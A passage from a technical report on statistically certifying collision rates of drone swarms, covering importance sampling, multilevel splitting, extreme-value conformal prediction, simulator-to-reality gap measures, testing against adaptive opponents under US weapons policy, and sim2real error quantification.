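Since h is never less than (1 − λ)·g, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − λ). The weighted results are no longer just zeros and ones, so the exact binomial bound does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein inequality instead, which takes the observed variance V of the weighted results into account. With probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/M) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(M − 1))

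To find the dangerous law, they train a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, on exploratory simulations and enclose the starting states that it classifies as likely failures. In one test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to keep its altitude within limits for five seconds. The true probability was about 0.0137. A million runs with β = 10^−6 gave a bound of 0.0138, while the binomial bound on ordinary runs was 0.0143. On a cruise-control problem with a true probability of 0.00845, the weighted bound also approached the true value much faster as the number of runs increased.

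However, these failures occur in about 1% of runs, and the bound is much less useful for failures near one in a million. At β = 0.05, its last term alone is about 8.6·W/M, so certifying a failure probability of 10^−6 takes at least 8.6 million missions even if none fails, compared with three million under the zero-failure rule.

A sharper inequality could narrow the gap, but it could not do much better than that without further assumptions. Collisions outside the region engineers have identified appear only in missions drawn from the original distribution, and the zero-failure rule still applies to those missions. Importance sampling is therefore much better for estimating the probability of known failure modes than for ruling out unknown ones.

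### Splitting

Splitting treats a rare collision as a series of less rare steps. For the crossing drones, the steps could be successively smaller distances between the closest pair, from 5 m down to 0.5 m. If p_k is the chance of reaching level k before the mission ends, given that the run has reached level k − 1, then

p = p_1·p_2·…·p_m

The algorithm estimates these probabilities one at a time:

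1. Start n runs, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or the mission ends. The share that reach the level is the estimate of p_1.
2. Copy the saved states of the successful runs until there are n runs again.
3. Continue every copy with new random gusts until it reaches the next level or the mission ends.
4. Repeat up to the collision level and multiply the shares.

Splitting needs no importance weights and treats the policy as a black box. The simulator must be able to save and restore the complete state of a mission, including any memory the policies keep. The mission must also remain random after a run is copied, because if only the starting positions are random, all the copies will repeat the same flight.

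Suppose splitting uses six levels with 1,000 runs each, and the probability of reaching each level from the previous one is 0.1. The collision probability is then 10^−6. Each estimated share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the six estimates were independent, their relative variances would add up to about 0.054, a relative error of 23%. Plain simulation needs about 18 million missions for the same error, while splitting uses 6,000 partial ones. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run share part of their history. After several rounds, most of the surviving runs may descend from a few of the original ones.

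The levels must also be well spaced. With too few levels, most runs die out before reaching the event, and with too many, the simulation becomes slow (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2026). Adaptive multilevel splitting sets the levels during the simulation. It ranks runs by the highest level they reached, removes the lowest-ranked ones and replaces them with copies of the others (*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, 2015).

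### Two vehicles changing lanes

In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) apply splitting to two automated vehicles on a three-lane road. The vehicles start in the outer lanes and move into the same gap in the middle lane at the same time. One of them detects the other once they are close enough. After a random reaction delay, it calculates the time to collision and returns to its original lane if this is 10 seconds or less. A simple formula, rather than a neural network, steers the vehicles.

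Because both vehicles are moving, Zaker and colleagues define the levels with six nested ellipses around each vehicle. A run reaches a level when the two vehicles' corresponding ellipses touch, and contact between the innermost pair represents a collision. Each trial uses 100 runs, called particles. When some particles reach a level, the algorithm copies each of them the same number of times and fills the remaining places with a random selection from the same group.

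The table shows averages over 100 trials for five sizes of the zone in which one vehicle detects the other. At size 1, the zone is an ellipse that just encloses the vehicle.

| Size of awareness zone | Splitting | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10^−4 | 1.8 × 10^−4 |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10^−5 | 7.9 × 10^−5 |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10^−6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10^−6 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10^−7 | 0 |

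Enlarging the zone by 10% cut the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. Splitting and plain simulation agree in the two cases where plain simulation found collisions, which supports the splitting estimates for probabilities down to about one in 10,000.

The third row is less reassuring because plain simulation found no collisions. Its two nonzero results are whole multiples of one in a million, which suggests about a million runs for each. If the third case also had a million runs and the splitting estimate is right, those runs should have produced about eight collisions, with only a 0.05% chance of none. The published results do not include the spread across trials, which would help explain the difference.

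### Measuring closeness in a chain of reactions

The efficiency of splitting depends on the score used to rank the runs. The smallest distance between any two drones, an obvious choice, can rank them poorly. Suppose drone A brakes in a gust and B swerves around it. B's swerve leaves C boxed in, and C hits D eight seconds after A braked. For most of that time, every pair may be at least 3 m apart, so the algorithm discards the run and instead copies runs in which two drones safely pass each other 1 m apart on steady courses.

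The best measure for splitting is the probability that a collision will happen, given the current joint state. This function is called the committor, and its average value at takeoff is the rare collision probability p. According to *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018), the committor gives the lowest variance when there are many runs, but computing it is usually much harder than estimating p itself. The paper adds that a very bad measure can make splitting worse than plain simulation.

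*On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) reports that, with many runs, even a poor measure gives a variance at most about twice that of plain simulation with the same number of runs. This bound is of little use for a one-in-a-million event, because 1,000 plain runs would nearly always give an estimate of zero. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that even in simple systems a poor measure can make the estimates converge far more slowly than the usual theory predicts. The problem disappeared when they used the committor.

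*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) tested drones without neural networks that moved into formation under a safety filter, which blocks dangerous moves. All 720 runs without the filter had a collision. With the filter, the paper's controller produced slight overlaps between drones in 5 of 21,088 runs. These runs come from many different experiments, so this rate is not the collision probability of any one swarm. Four of the five overlaps were jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, where the filter had thousands of times found no safe move and used the least bad one instead. This suggests ranking runs by how many drones have no safe move left, and using distance only for the last few levels.

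*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose failure depends on the timing of several smaller events. In one example, power is lost only if a battery backup fails before the electricity grid does. A measure that counts failed components can't distinguish this order from the reverse. The paper's method searches backward from the failure and ranks states by the steps still needed to reach it, given the time left on each component's timer.

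This search requires a formal model with discrete states and timers, so it does not directly cover drones in continuous flight. However, the simulator can still use one idea from the 2026 paper and stop a run as soon as a failure is no longer possible in the time remaining. For the swarm, that might be after all the drones have crossed and are flying apart.

Engineers could also train a network to predict from the joint state whether a collision will follow. Yang and colleagues point out that rare events provide very little training data, since ordinary simulation yields only about one example in 1/p runs. For the drones, training could start with near misses and move to smaller distances as splitting produces more examples.

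The team can first test any measure on a more common event, such as two drones coming within 1.5 m of each other, and compare the result with plain simulation. It can then estimate the collision probability with several different measures. If the results differ by more than their stated errors, at least one measure is missing a chain of events that leads to a collision. Even if the results agree, all the measures could be missing the same chain.

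No published study appears to apply importance sampling or splitting to a large swarm steered by neural networks. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, call estimating the probability of rarely reached unsafe sets "particularly challenging" and give a mid-air collision as an example. Some tools in their competition support splitting, and one derives the closeness measure automatically, but none of the benchmarks is a neural-controlled swarm. The large efficiency gains reported for one or two vehicles may not hold for 20 drones.

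### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Engineers have used these methods longest in aviation. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers validate the systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and recommend an escape maneuver. The engineers simulate encounters drawn from statistical models of air traffic, some of which researchers fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. These models preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

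Engineers usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, rather than actual collisions. The chance that such an event is an actual collision is probably below 0.1, so near misses are at least ten times as common, and they can be simulated without the exact shapes of the aircraft. A swarm team could similarly count approaches within 1.5 m, but it would have to measure how often these become collisions, and that share could change with every new policy.

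Near misses are still rare, so engineers use importance sampling to generate dangerous encounters more often, sometimes choosing the proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method. They also compare the risk with and without a collision warning system. From simulations, they estimate that TCAS, the system airliners now carry, reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions.

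The simulated encounters usually involve two aircraft, which is reasonable because most real encounters have only one intruder. Among the crossing drones, avoiding one neighbor can create a conflict with another, so success in two-aircraft encounters is weak evidence that the 190 interacting pairs in the swarm will avoid collisions.

### Stress testing

Stress testing looks for failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. In the simplest version, engineers vary speeds, accelerations and miss distances by hand to create difficult encounters. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures automatically. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of its first applications, and researchers have since used it on autonomous cars and language models.

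The search may return a flight in which ordinary gusts lead to a collision. Under a continuous sampling law, that exact flight has a probability of zero. The failure rate depends on the total probability of all flights that end in a collision, which the search does not calculate. Yang and colleagues likewise note that finding a prompt that causes a language model to misbehave does not show how frequent the behavior is.

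Stress testing can still supply the more dangerous distribution of missions that importance sampling draws from. Suppose a search has found three kinds of collision. Engineers define each kind precisely, sample new missions near the collisions found, and use the importance weights to estimate the total probability of the three kinds. Suppose this gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^−6 with β = 0.025. They also fly 3.7 million ordinary missions and see no other kind of collision, which limits the total probability of all unknown kinds to 10^−6 at the same β. Together, these limits show that the collision probability is at most 3 × 10^−6, with β = 0.05. The ordinary missions still account for most of the testing, but collisions of known kinds no longer loosen the bound on unknown kinds.

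### Extending conformal intervals with extreme-value theory

For rare events, conformal prediction can give an infinitely wide tube, as it does for an ε of 10^−5 with 10,000 calibration missions. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gets a finite threshold by extrapolating from the largest scores.

Extreme-value theory says that above a high enough limit u, the scores S of a wide class of systems approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

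P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u)·(1 + ξ·(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with no upper end, while a negative one means that the scores have a maximum. Engineers estimate both from the scores above u, then solve for the score that new missions exceed with probability ε:

threshold = u + (σ/ξ)·[ (P(S > u)/ε)^ξ − 1 ]

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 missions have a position error above 1 m, and the fit gives σ = 0.2 m and ξ = 0.1. For ε = 10^−5, the threshold is 3.7 m. It would be 2.7 m if ξ were close to 0 and 5.5 m if ξ were 0.2. The 500 large errors are barely enough to distinguish these values of ξ.

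In simulations by Pasche and colleagues, thresholds computed directly from the fitted values were often too low for small calibration sets and very small ε. They therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold. If new missions exceed the true threshold with probability ε₁, and the interval's upper end is too low with probability at most ε₂, coverage is at least (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). Setting both to ε/2 gives coverage of at least 1 − ε. For ε = 10^−5, this requires an interval with 99.9995% confidence, which they had to calculate from only 50 large values when they used 1,000 calibration scores.

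The most cautious version of the method reached its target coverage in nearly all simulations, which used 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores and values of ε down to 10^−5. But in the most extreme case, the interval calculation failed numerically in 85% of repetitions.

Pasche and colleagues also predicted the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At ε = 0.0001, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals, while the extrapolated intervals were finite and reached the target coverage. But at that target, only 1.4 misses are expected in 38 years, and a method that missed twice as often would still have a 23% chance of at most one miss.

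The resulting guarantee now depends on assumptions about the distribution. The limit u must be high enough for the approximation to hold, and the confidence interval must be accurate. Most importantly, whatever causes the extreme errors must already show up in the moderately large ones. If a motor fails in one mission out of 50,000 and sends a drone hundreds of meters off course, there is an 82% chance that 10,000 calibration missions contain no such failure. In that case, the fitted tail would give a threshold of a few meters, and new missions would exceed it at least twice as often as guaranteed.

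## How a difference between simulator and reality changes the guarantee

All the bounds so far apply only to simulated missions. Suppose a simulator leaves out downwash, the air that a drone's rotors push down onto anything below it. Three million simulated missions without a collision then show only that collisions are rare among drones without downwash. To extend the result to real flights, engineers need a limit τ on how far the real distribution of missions may be from the simulated one. How much τ changes the guarantee depends heavily on how they measure that distance.

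Write p_sim for the probability that a simulated mission ends in a collision, and p_real for the probability that a real one does.

### Three distances and a rare event

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A collision is one such event, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + τ

If p_sim is 10^−6 and τ is 0.01, the bound on the real collision probability is 0.010001. The real probability can come close to this bound. For example, reality might match the simulator except that, in one mission out of 100, an overheated motor cuts out and the drone falls onto another. The total variation and the real collision probability are then both about 0.01. A team that knows only τ cannot rule this out, so it cannot claim a failure probability below τ.

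Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over real missions of ln(real density/simulated density). Reducing each mission to a verdict of "collision" or "no collision" can never increase it, so the two probabilities must satisfy

p_real·ln(p_real/p_sim) + (1 − p_real)·ln((1 − p_real)/(1 − p_sim)) ≤ τ

With the same p_sim and τ, the largest p_real that satisfies this bound is about 0.0016. Relative entropy grows with the factor by which an event becomes more common, and raising the collision probability from one in a million to one in 100 would take a relative entropy of about 0.08. But a gap of 0.01 represents different amounts of error under the two measures, because a relative entropy of 0.01 allows a total variation of up to 0.07.

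Engineers can also limit the likelihood ratio. If no mission is more than B times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

p_real ≤ B·p_sim

If B = 2, a probability bound of one in a million in the simulator becomes two in a million in reality. The ratio of real to simulated probability density is the importance weight used in rare-event simulation, with the simulator as the proposal distribution.

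| Clean missions (β = 0.05) | Bound on p_sim | p_real, total variation 0.01 | p_real, relative entropy 0.01 | p_real, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 10^−3 | 0.011 | 0.0082 | 0.002 |
| 3 million | 10^−6 | 0.010001 | 0.0016 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| 3 billion | 10^−9 | 0.010000001 | 0.0008 | 2 × 10^−9 |

More simulation lowers p_sim but leaves τ unchanged. Under total variation, the bound never falls below τ. Under relative entropy, it falls roughly like τ/ln(1/p_sim), so going from three million missions to three billion only halves it. Of the three measures, only the likelihood ratio gives a bound that shrinks in proportion to p_sim. A team that wants to certify a real failure probability of 0.001 under total variation must show that τ is below 0.001. If τ is 0.0005, about 5,990 simulated missions without a failure are enough to cover the remaining 0.0005.

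### Small errors add up in a swarm

A swarm mission involves many random numbers, and small errors in each can add up to a large total. Suppose the 6,000 gust values for 20 drones are independent normal variables, and the real mean of each differs from the simulated mean by 1% of its standard deviation. The total variation distance between the simulated and real gusts is then about 0.30, as is the relative entropy. The likelihood ratio of real to simulated gusts grows without limit as the gusts become more extreme in the direction of the shift.

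A limit B on the likelihood ratio works better for a condition that varies between missions but stays fixed during each one. If strong wind occurs in 10% of simulated missions and at most 20% of real ones, B is 2, provided that the simulator accurately models how the swarm flies in each kind of wind.

Engineers can also compare one number per mission instead of whole trajectories. Summarizing the trajectories never increases total variation or relative entropy, so τ may be much smaller for the largest position error than for all 12,000 state values. But reducing each mission to its verdict goes too far, because the total variation is then the difference between p_real and p_sim, which is what the engineers were trying to find out.

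### Raising the conformal threshold

Robust conformal prediction allows for a gap by using a higher threshold. Hashemi and colleagues add it to the tubes they build from a surrogate network. They measure the gap by an f-divergence:

D_f = ∫ f(real density/simulated density) × (simulated density)

The method covers every real distribution whose f-divergence from the simulator's distribution is at most τ (an f-divergence ball). Setting f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation, and f(z) = z·ln z gives relative entropy.

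The engineers first work out the lowest real coverage that a given simulated coverage could turn into. They then reverse the calculation to find the simulated coverage they need. For total variation, this replaces ε by an adjusted value:

ε_adjusted = 1 − (1 + 1/M)·(1 − ε + τ)

For large M, this is close to ε − τ. With 1,000 calibration missions, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, the threshold moves from the 951st smallest score to the 962nd.

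If ε is no larger than τ, the method has no finite threshold, because the simulated tube would have to cover at least 100% of missions. If ε is only slightly larger than τ, the calibration set has to be large. For ε = 0.01, 99 missions are enough without a gap, but τ = 0.009 raises the number to about 1,000. Relative entropy has no such cutoff, but it can require far more missions. For ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.01, the adjusted value is about 1.7 × 10^−8, which requires about 60 million calibration missions instead of the 999 needed without a gap.

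In their experiments, Hashemi and colleagues fixed τ in advance, then created a "real" system by adding noise to the simulated one. They used 300,000 trajectories to check that the total variation between the two score distributions was below τ. The table shows how often scores in the noisier system stayed under the threshold. The oscillator is an unstable system with two state variables.

| System | Chosen τ | Measured gap | Target coverage | Coverage with adjustment | Coverage without |
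|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 1.8 times the noise variance | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, 2.2 times the noise variance | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator, 1.9 times the noise variance | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The guarantee failed in every case when the gap between simulator and reality was ignored, but held by a wide margin after the adjustment. For the oscillator, the method required 99.5% coverage in the simulator so that at least 77% would remain in reality, but coverage fell by less than four percentage points. The drop was smaller than the adjustment allowed for because total variation includes differences anywhere in the distribution, and few of them were near the threshold in this case.

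All 10,000 of the quadcopter's test runs stayed inside the tubes with or without the adjustment, probably because the surrogate's sound enclosure was already loose.

These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that the method suits a real swarm. The second system was another simulation, so the gap between it and the first was easy to measure and keep below τ. The target coverages of 70% to 80% are also far too low for collision avoidance. With a τ of 0.15, no method based on total variation alone can guarantee more than 85% coverage.

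### Distances measured in meters

Total variation and relative entropy do not depend on how far apart two missions are. If neither the simulator nor reality had any randomness, and every real drone flew 1 mm to the left of its simulated path, the total variation would be 1, the largest possible value.

Wasserstein distances avoid this by pairing simulated missions with real ones so that the pairs are as similar as possible. For the crossing drones, the difference within a pair could be the largest distance between any drone's simulated and real positions at any moment. A bound on the ∞-Wasserstein distance limits this difference for every pair, while a bound on the 1-Wasserstein distance limits only the average.

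The limit for every pair is very useful for rare events. If τ is 0.1 m, the distance between any two drones changes by at most 0.2 m, so a real collision corresponds to a simulated mission in which two drones came within 0.7 m of each other. Therefore

p_real ≤ P( two simulated drones come within 0.5 + 2τ meters )

Since nothing is added to the probability, more simulation keeps improving the bound. The team only has to replace 0.5 m with 0.7 m in its safety rule. It is hard to justify the limit for every mission, including those where something unusual happens.

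Pantazis and Chong use the weaker 1-Wasserstein distance. They surround each sampled trajectory with all the trajectories within a distance R of it, then fit the reachable sets so that these fit inside too, apart from any slack that the program allows. If ε bounds the probability that a new simulated trajectory has a neighbor within R that leaves the sets, then

real violation probability ≤ ε + τ/R

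The added term follows from the pairing. If the average displacement is τ, at most a fraction τ/R of the pairs can be more than R apart. In the remaining pairs, the real trajectory is within R of the simulated one, so it is one of the neighbors that ε already covers.

For rare collisions, this requires an extremely accurate simulator. If the policy keeps drones 2 m apart, each can stray by up to 0.75 m before two can collide, so R cannot exceed 0.75 m. To keep τ/R below 0.001, the average displacement τ must then be less than 0.75 mm. The requirement is this strict because an average of 0.75 mm could come from one mission in 1,000 being off by 0.75 m while the rest match the simulator exactly.

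Pantazis and Chong tested the bound on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 time steps. They fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories, then slightly shifted the means of the initial state and disturbance and increased their standard deviations by 5%. With 3,000 test trajectories, the measured violation rate was below the bound in all five repetitions. This is weak evidence if the bound was loose. Their Wasserstein radius τ was 0.0243, and if R was 0.03, the size of the perturbation in their other test, the τ/R term in the bound would alone be 0.81.

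### Generating data for a changed environment

It is also possible to move the simulated distribution closer to reality, so that a smaller τ is enough. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, do this for a vehicle that has to avoid other moving agents. They assume that something observable, such as traffic density, indicates which kind of environment the vehicle is in. The method then works as follows:

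1. Before deployment, train a diffusion model on data from several environments. This is a generative neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Here it learns to produce prediction errors typical of a given traffic density.
2. During deployment, measure the current density and generate 500 to 1,000 artificial prediction errors for it.
3. Compute a conformal threshold from these errors and add a margin for the remaining difference between the model and reality.
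4. Plan a path that avoids the resulting regions, and repeat at the next time step.

The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. The obstacles were slightly faster than in the original calibration data, and their destinations shifted sideways between environments. The diffusion model was trained on five such environments, and the vehicle drove in those five and five others. The observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed.

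When the vehicle planned its whole path at the start, the original calibration data led to frequent safety violations. Generated data without a margin still led to some violations. With the margin, the regions reached their 90% coverage target in all ten environments, and the vehicle was almost always safe. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even when coverage was below the target.

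Rahaman and colleagues either estimate the margin from real data or calculate it from the diffusion model's errors on held-out data. For an environment without data, they combine data from the most similar environments, which works only if the environment lies between them. The calculated margin is derived from a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is a kind of average, so the bound alone does not limit the largest displacement.

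Generating the data and planning took less than 0.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.042 seconds for planning alone. The paper describes this as fast enough for real time, although its simulated vehicle moves in steps of 0.125 seconds. The method also assumes that the obstacles don't react to the vehicle, whereas drones in a swarm react to each other.

Generated missions have the same limitation as simulated ones. A million of them will contain no motor failures if the training data had none.

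### Which physical errors each distance captures

The right distance depends on what is wrong with the simulator.

| Error | Total variation | Relative entropy and B | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind is slightly stronger on every flight | can be large | B may have no limit | small |
| The simulator leaves out downwash | at most the share of missions in which one drone passes over another | can be very large or infinite | small on average, but large in some missions |
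| Controls respond 0.1 seconds late | can be close to 1 | can be very large or infinite | about 0.5 m at 5 m/s, or more if the passing order changes |
| Sensors drop out in 0.3% of real missions but never in the simulator | 0.003 | infinite | small on average, but large in some missions |

Downwash is particularly dangerous because it occurs when drones are already close. Suppose one drone passes over another in 3% of missions, and the downwash pushes the lower one down by 0.3 m. The total variation is at most 0.03 and the average displacement is only 9 mm, yet nearly all the real collisions could happen in those missions. Including downwash in the simulator, even roughly, is much better than using a larger τ to compensate for leaving it out.

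The same is true of sensor dropout. If the simulator never produces a dropout, the likelihood ratio is infinite. If dropouts occur in 1% of simulated missions and at most 1% of real ones, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, assuming the simulator gets everything else right. Including known faults more often than they really occur therefore barely raises B. It raises p_sim if the policy performs badly when they occur, but the team needs to know about that weakness anyway.

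A delay usually moves a drone by a fraction of a meter, but it can occasionally change which of two drones goes first and send both along completely different paths. Rahaman and colleagues describe a measure that suits this mixture, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. It allows every mission to move by a small distance r and a share ρ of missions to change in any way at all. For the crossing drones, this gives

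p_real ≤ P( two simulated drones come within 0.5 + 2r meters ) + ρ

The share ρ then limits what the team can claim, just as τ does under total variation.

Many robustness tests don't measure the distance between the original environment and the changed one. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested a neural network that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. In the hardest test, they changed the aerodynamic model, limited the throttle, added noise and delay, and changed the target speed in mid-flight. They also narrowed the permitted speed error from 5% to 2%, so the results reflect both a harder environment and a stricter rule.

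The network met the requirement in 60% of 20 runs on its own, 75% with a simple filter that limits sudden throttle changes, and 95% with a filter based on conformal prediction. But 19 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure probability as high as 22%, by the exact binomial bound at β = 0.05. The calibration data came from normal conditions, so the conformal guarantee does not carry over to stressed conditions without a bound on how much the two differ.

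### Opponents who choose their behavior

All these distances compare two probability distributions, but an opponent does not have to follow any fixed distribution. People trying to break up a swarm can watch how it reacts, find its weaknesses and exploit them every time.

Suppose an opponent sends an interceptor drone toward the swarm from one of 50 directions, and the policy always fails against one direction and never against the others. If the simulator picks directions uniformly at random, the failure probability is 2%. If the opponent finds the weak direction and always uses it, the failure probability is 100%. Always using one direction makes it 50 times as likely as in the simulator, which is a likelihood ratio of 50, so the real failure probability can be up to 50 times the simulated one.

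If the list of tactics is short, engineers can test each one separately. If they run 2,995 missions against each of the 50 directions without a failure, they can claim a failure probability of at most 0.001 whichever direction the opponent picks, deliberately or at random. They don't need to divide β among the directions, because they make the claim only if every direction passes, and a direction with a failure probability above 0.001 has at most a 5% chance of passing. The tests take about 150,000 missions, or two and a half hours on one machine that simulates 1,000 times faster than real time.

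This guarantee covers only the tactics on the list. If the interceptor can change direction at ten points during the mission, with 50 options each time, there are about 10^17 tactics. Engineers can train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning and add the worst tactics it finds to the list, but the search may miss others.

Worst-case treatment can handle an opponent without a list of its possible behaviors or their probabilities. The method of Pantazis and Chong can be used this way because it counts a trajectory as a violation if any perturbation up to size R would move it outside the fitted sets. Starts and gusts remain random, but the opponent may choose the perturbation after seeing them. In tests with 500 and 1,000 sampled trajectories and perturbations of up to 0.03 in each coordinate, the measured violation rate stayed below the theoretical bound for all three kinds of fitted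 set.

Their program checks the corners of the region of possible perturbations. A box around two state variables has four corners, but a box around the joint state of 20 drones has about 10^36. Some simple shapes don't require checking corners. For a ball, for example, engineers can calculate directly how much to enlarge the radius.

A more serious problem is the size of R, which has to cover the drones' reactions as well as the opponent's direct effect. A false position signal that shifts each drone's estimate by at most 0.1 m may fit within a small R if the drones react mildly. An interceptor that makes ten drones swerve by 5 m requires an R of at least 5 m, and the resulting sets would be too large to prove separation. Engineers could instead use a sound method to enclose everything the opponent might do, but they would then face the usual difficulty of working in 120 dimensions.

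The safety rule also has to be achievable. An interceptor that is faster than the drones can always ram one of them, so if the rule forbids all collisions, the worst-case failure probability is 1 for any policy. A rule that forbids only collisions between the swarm's own drones is more useful.

Combining the two approaches seems best for a swarm. Worst-case margins suit small disturbances with a known physical limit, and separate tests suit large maneuvers. The report on such tests should list the tactics tested, since the guarantee applies only to those.

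### Adaptive adversaries in US weapons policy

US military policy, mainly Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing against opponents who adapt. The directive applies to armed systems, so it would not cover an unarmed swarm like the crossing drones.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described the directive's testing requirements as current policy. President Trump has since ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The requirements below come from the 2023 text and may change. In a letter about the planned update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent foreign adversaries from manipulating such weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm.

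The 2023 text requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of hardware and software. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that a system works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous version was stricter because it said "ensure" instead. The newer wording is closer to what sampling can deliver, since no number of simulated missions can guarantee anything about an opponent.

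A bound for one fixed sampling law would probably not satisfy this requirement on its own, because an adaptive adversary can depart from that law. The phrase "realistic and practicable" suggests a limited range of countermeasures, which could be listed and tested separately. The directive's definition of failure includes several tactics that could go on such a list, among them jamming, false signals, decoys and cyberattacks, but it also includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

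The directive sets no numerical limits such as ε or β. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it requires a senior official to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testing must also include analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior, which matters for swarms because a chain of reactions may appear only when many drones fly together.

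Some of the rules resemble the conditions for a statistical guarantee. An autonomous weapon approved after senior review must go through that review again if its algorithms, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the approval covered. The military must also monitor for changes that call for more testing. A PAC guarantee is stricter, since even a small change invalidates it.

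The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms with new data, which helps the military respond to a new enemy tactic. It calls for automated tools such as simulation, whenever feasible, to check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. Repeating the 150,000 missions against 50 tactics for each reprogrammed policy would take only hours, but the results would still depend on how well the simulator represents the new tactic.

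## Using real trials to measure and correct simulator error

Only real missions can show how far a simulator is from reality, and published tests of physical swarms include few missions. For example, *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests drones that carry a shared load in ten hardware scenarios. Ten missions without a failure show only that the failure probability is at most 26%, with 95% confidence (β = 0.05). Sixty missions without a failure would lower that bound to 4.9%.

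More simulation cannot lower the 4.9% bound unless the engineers assume something about how the simulator relates to reality. Suppose the simulator is perfect except that it leaves out radio interference, which causes a collision in 4.8% of real missions. There would still be about a 5% chance that sixty real missions all succeeded. The simulated missions would look the same whether or not interference occurred in reality, so running a million more would not reveal it.

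Ordinary missions also provide little data on close encounters. If two drones come within 1 m of each other in 1% of missions, there is a 55% chance that this never happens in 60 missions. The team could then compare the simulator with reality at thousands of moments without learning how accurate the simulator is at the distances where collisions happen.

### Measuring the error of a single step

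Engineers get more data from each flight if they compare the simulator with the flight log one step at a time. They give the simulator the drone's recorded state and action, then compare the predicted next state with the recorded one. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a real quadcopter chasing a virtual drone in an indoor arena. Because the target was virtual, the flight log contains no data on aerodynamic interaction between the two drones.

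In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) turn such comparisons into a guarantee. They compare a simple vehicle model with a four-legged robot and a small wheeled robot. After N independent one-step comparisons, the chance that a new error exceeds the largest observed one is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, where β = (1 − ε)^N as in the zero-failure rule. They then test the controller in simulation, adding a random error no larger than the largest observed one to every step.

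For the 20 crossing drones, 60 real missions contain 6,000 steps but count as only 60 samples, and the bound has to hold at every step. Engineers can therefore give each mission one score, its largest one-step error. At β = 0.05, at most 4.9% of new missions will then exceed the highest score, the same limit as before.

Drawing the simulated errors independently is also a problem because they largely cancel out, whereas a weak motor or an unmodeled steady wind pushes the same way at every step. One hundred errors of 1 cm in the same direction add up to 1 m, while one hundred independent errors drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 cm typically add up to about 6 cm. A controller could therefore pass the simulated test and fail in reality, even if no single error exceeded its bound.

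### Simulation-gap functions

If a model is accurate in slow flight but not in fast turns, a single error bound for all states is needlessly loose in slow flight. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) instead bounds the one-step error separately for each state x and action u. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) computes such a function for systems without randomness, using a formula with adjustable weights. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replace the formula with a neural network, which can fit more complicated errors. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extend the method to simulators with random noise.

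The construction has four steps:

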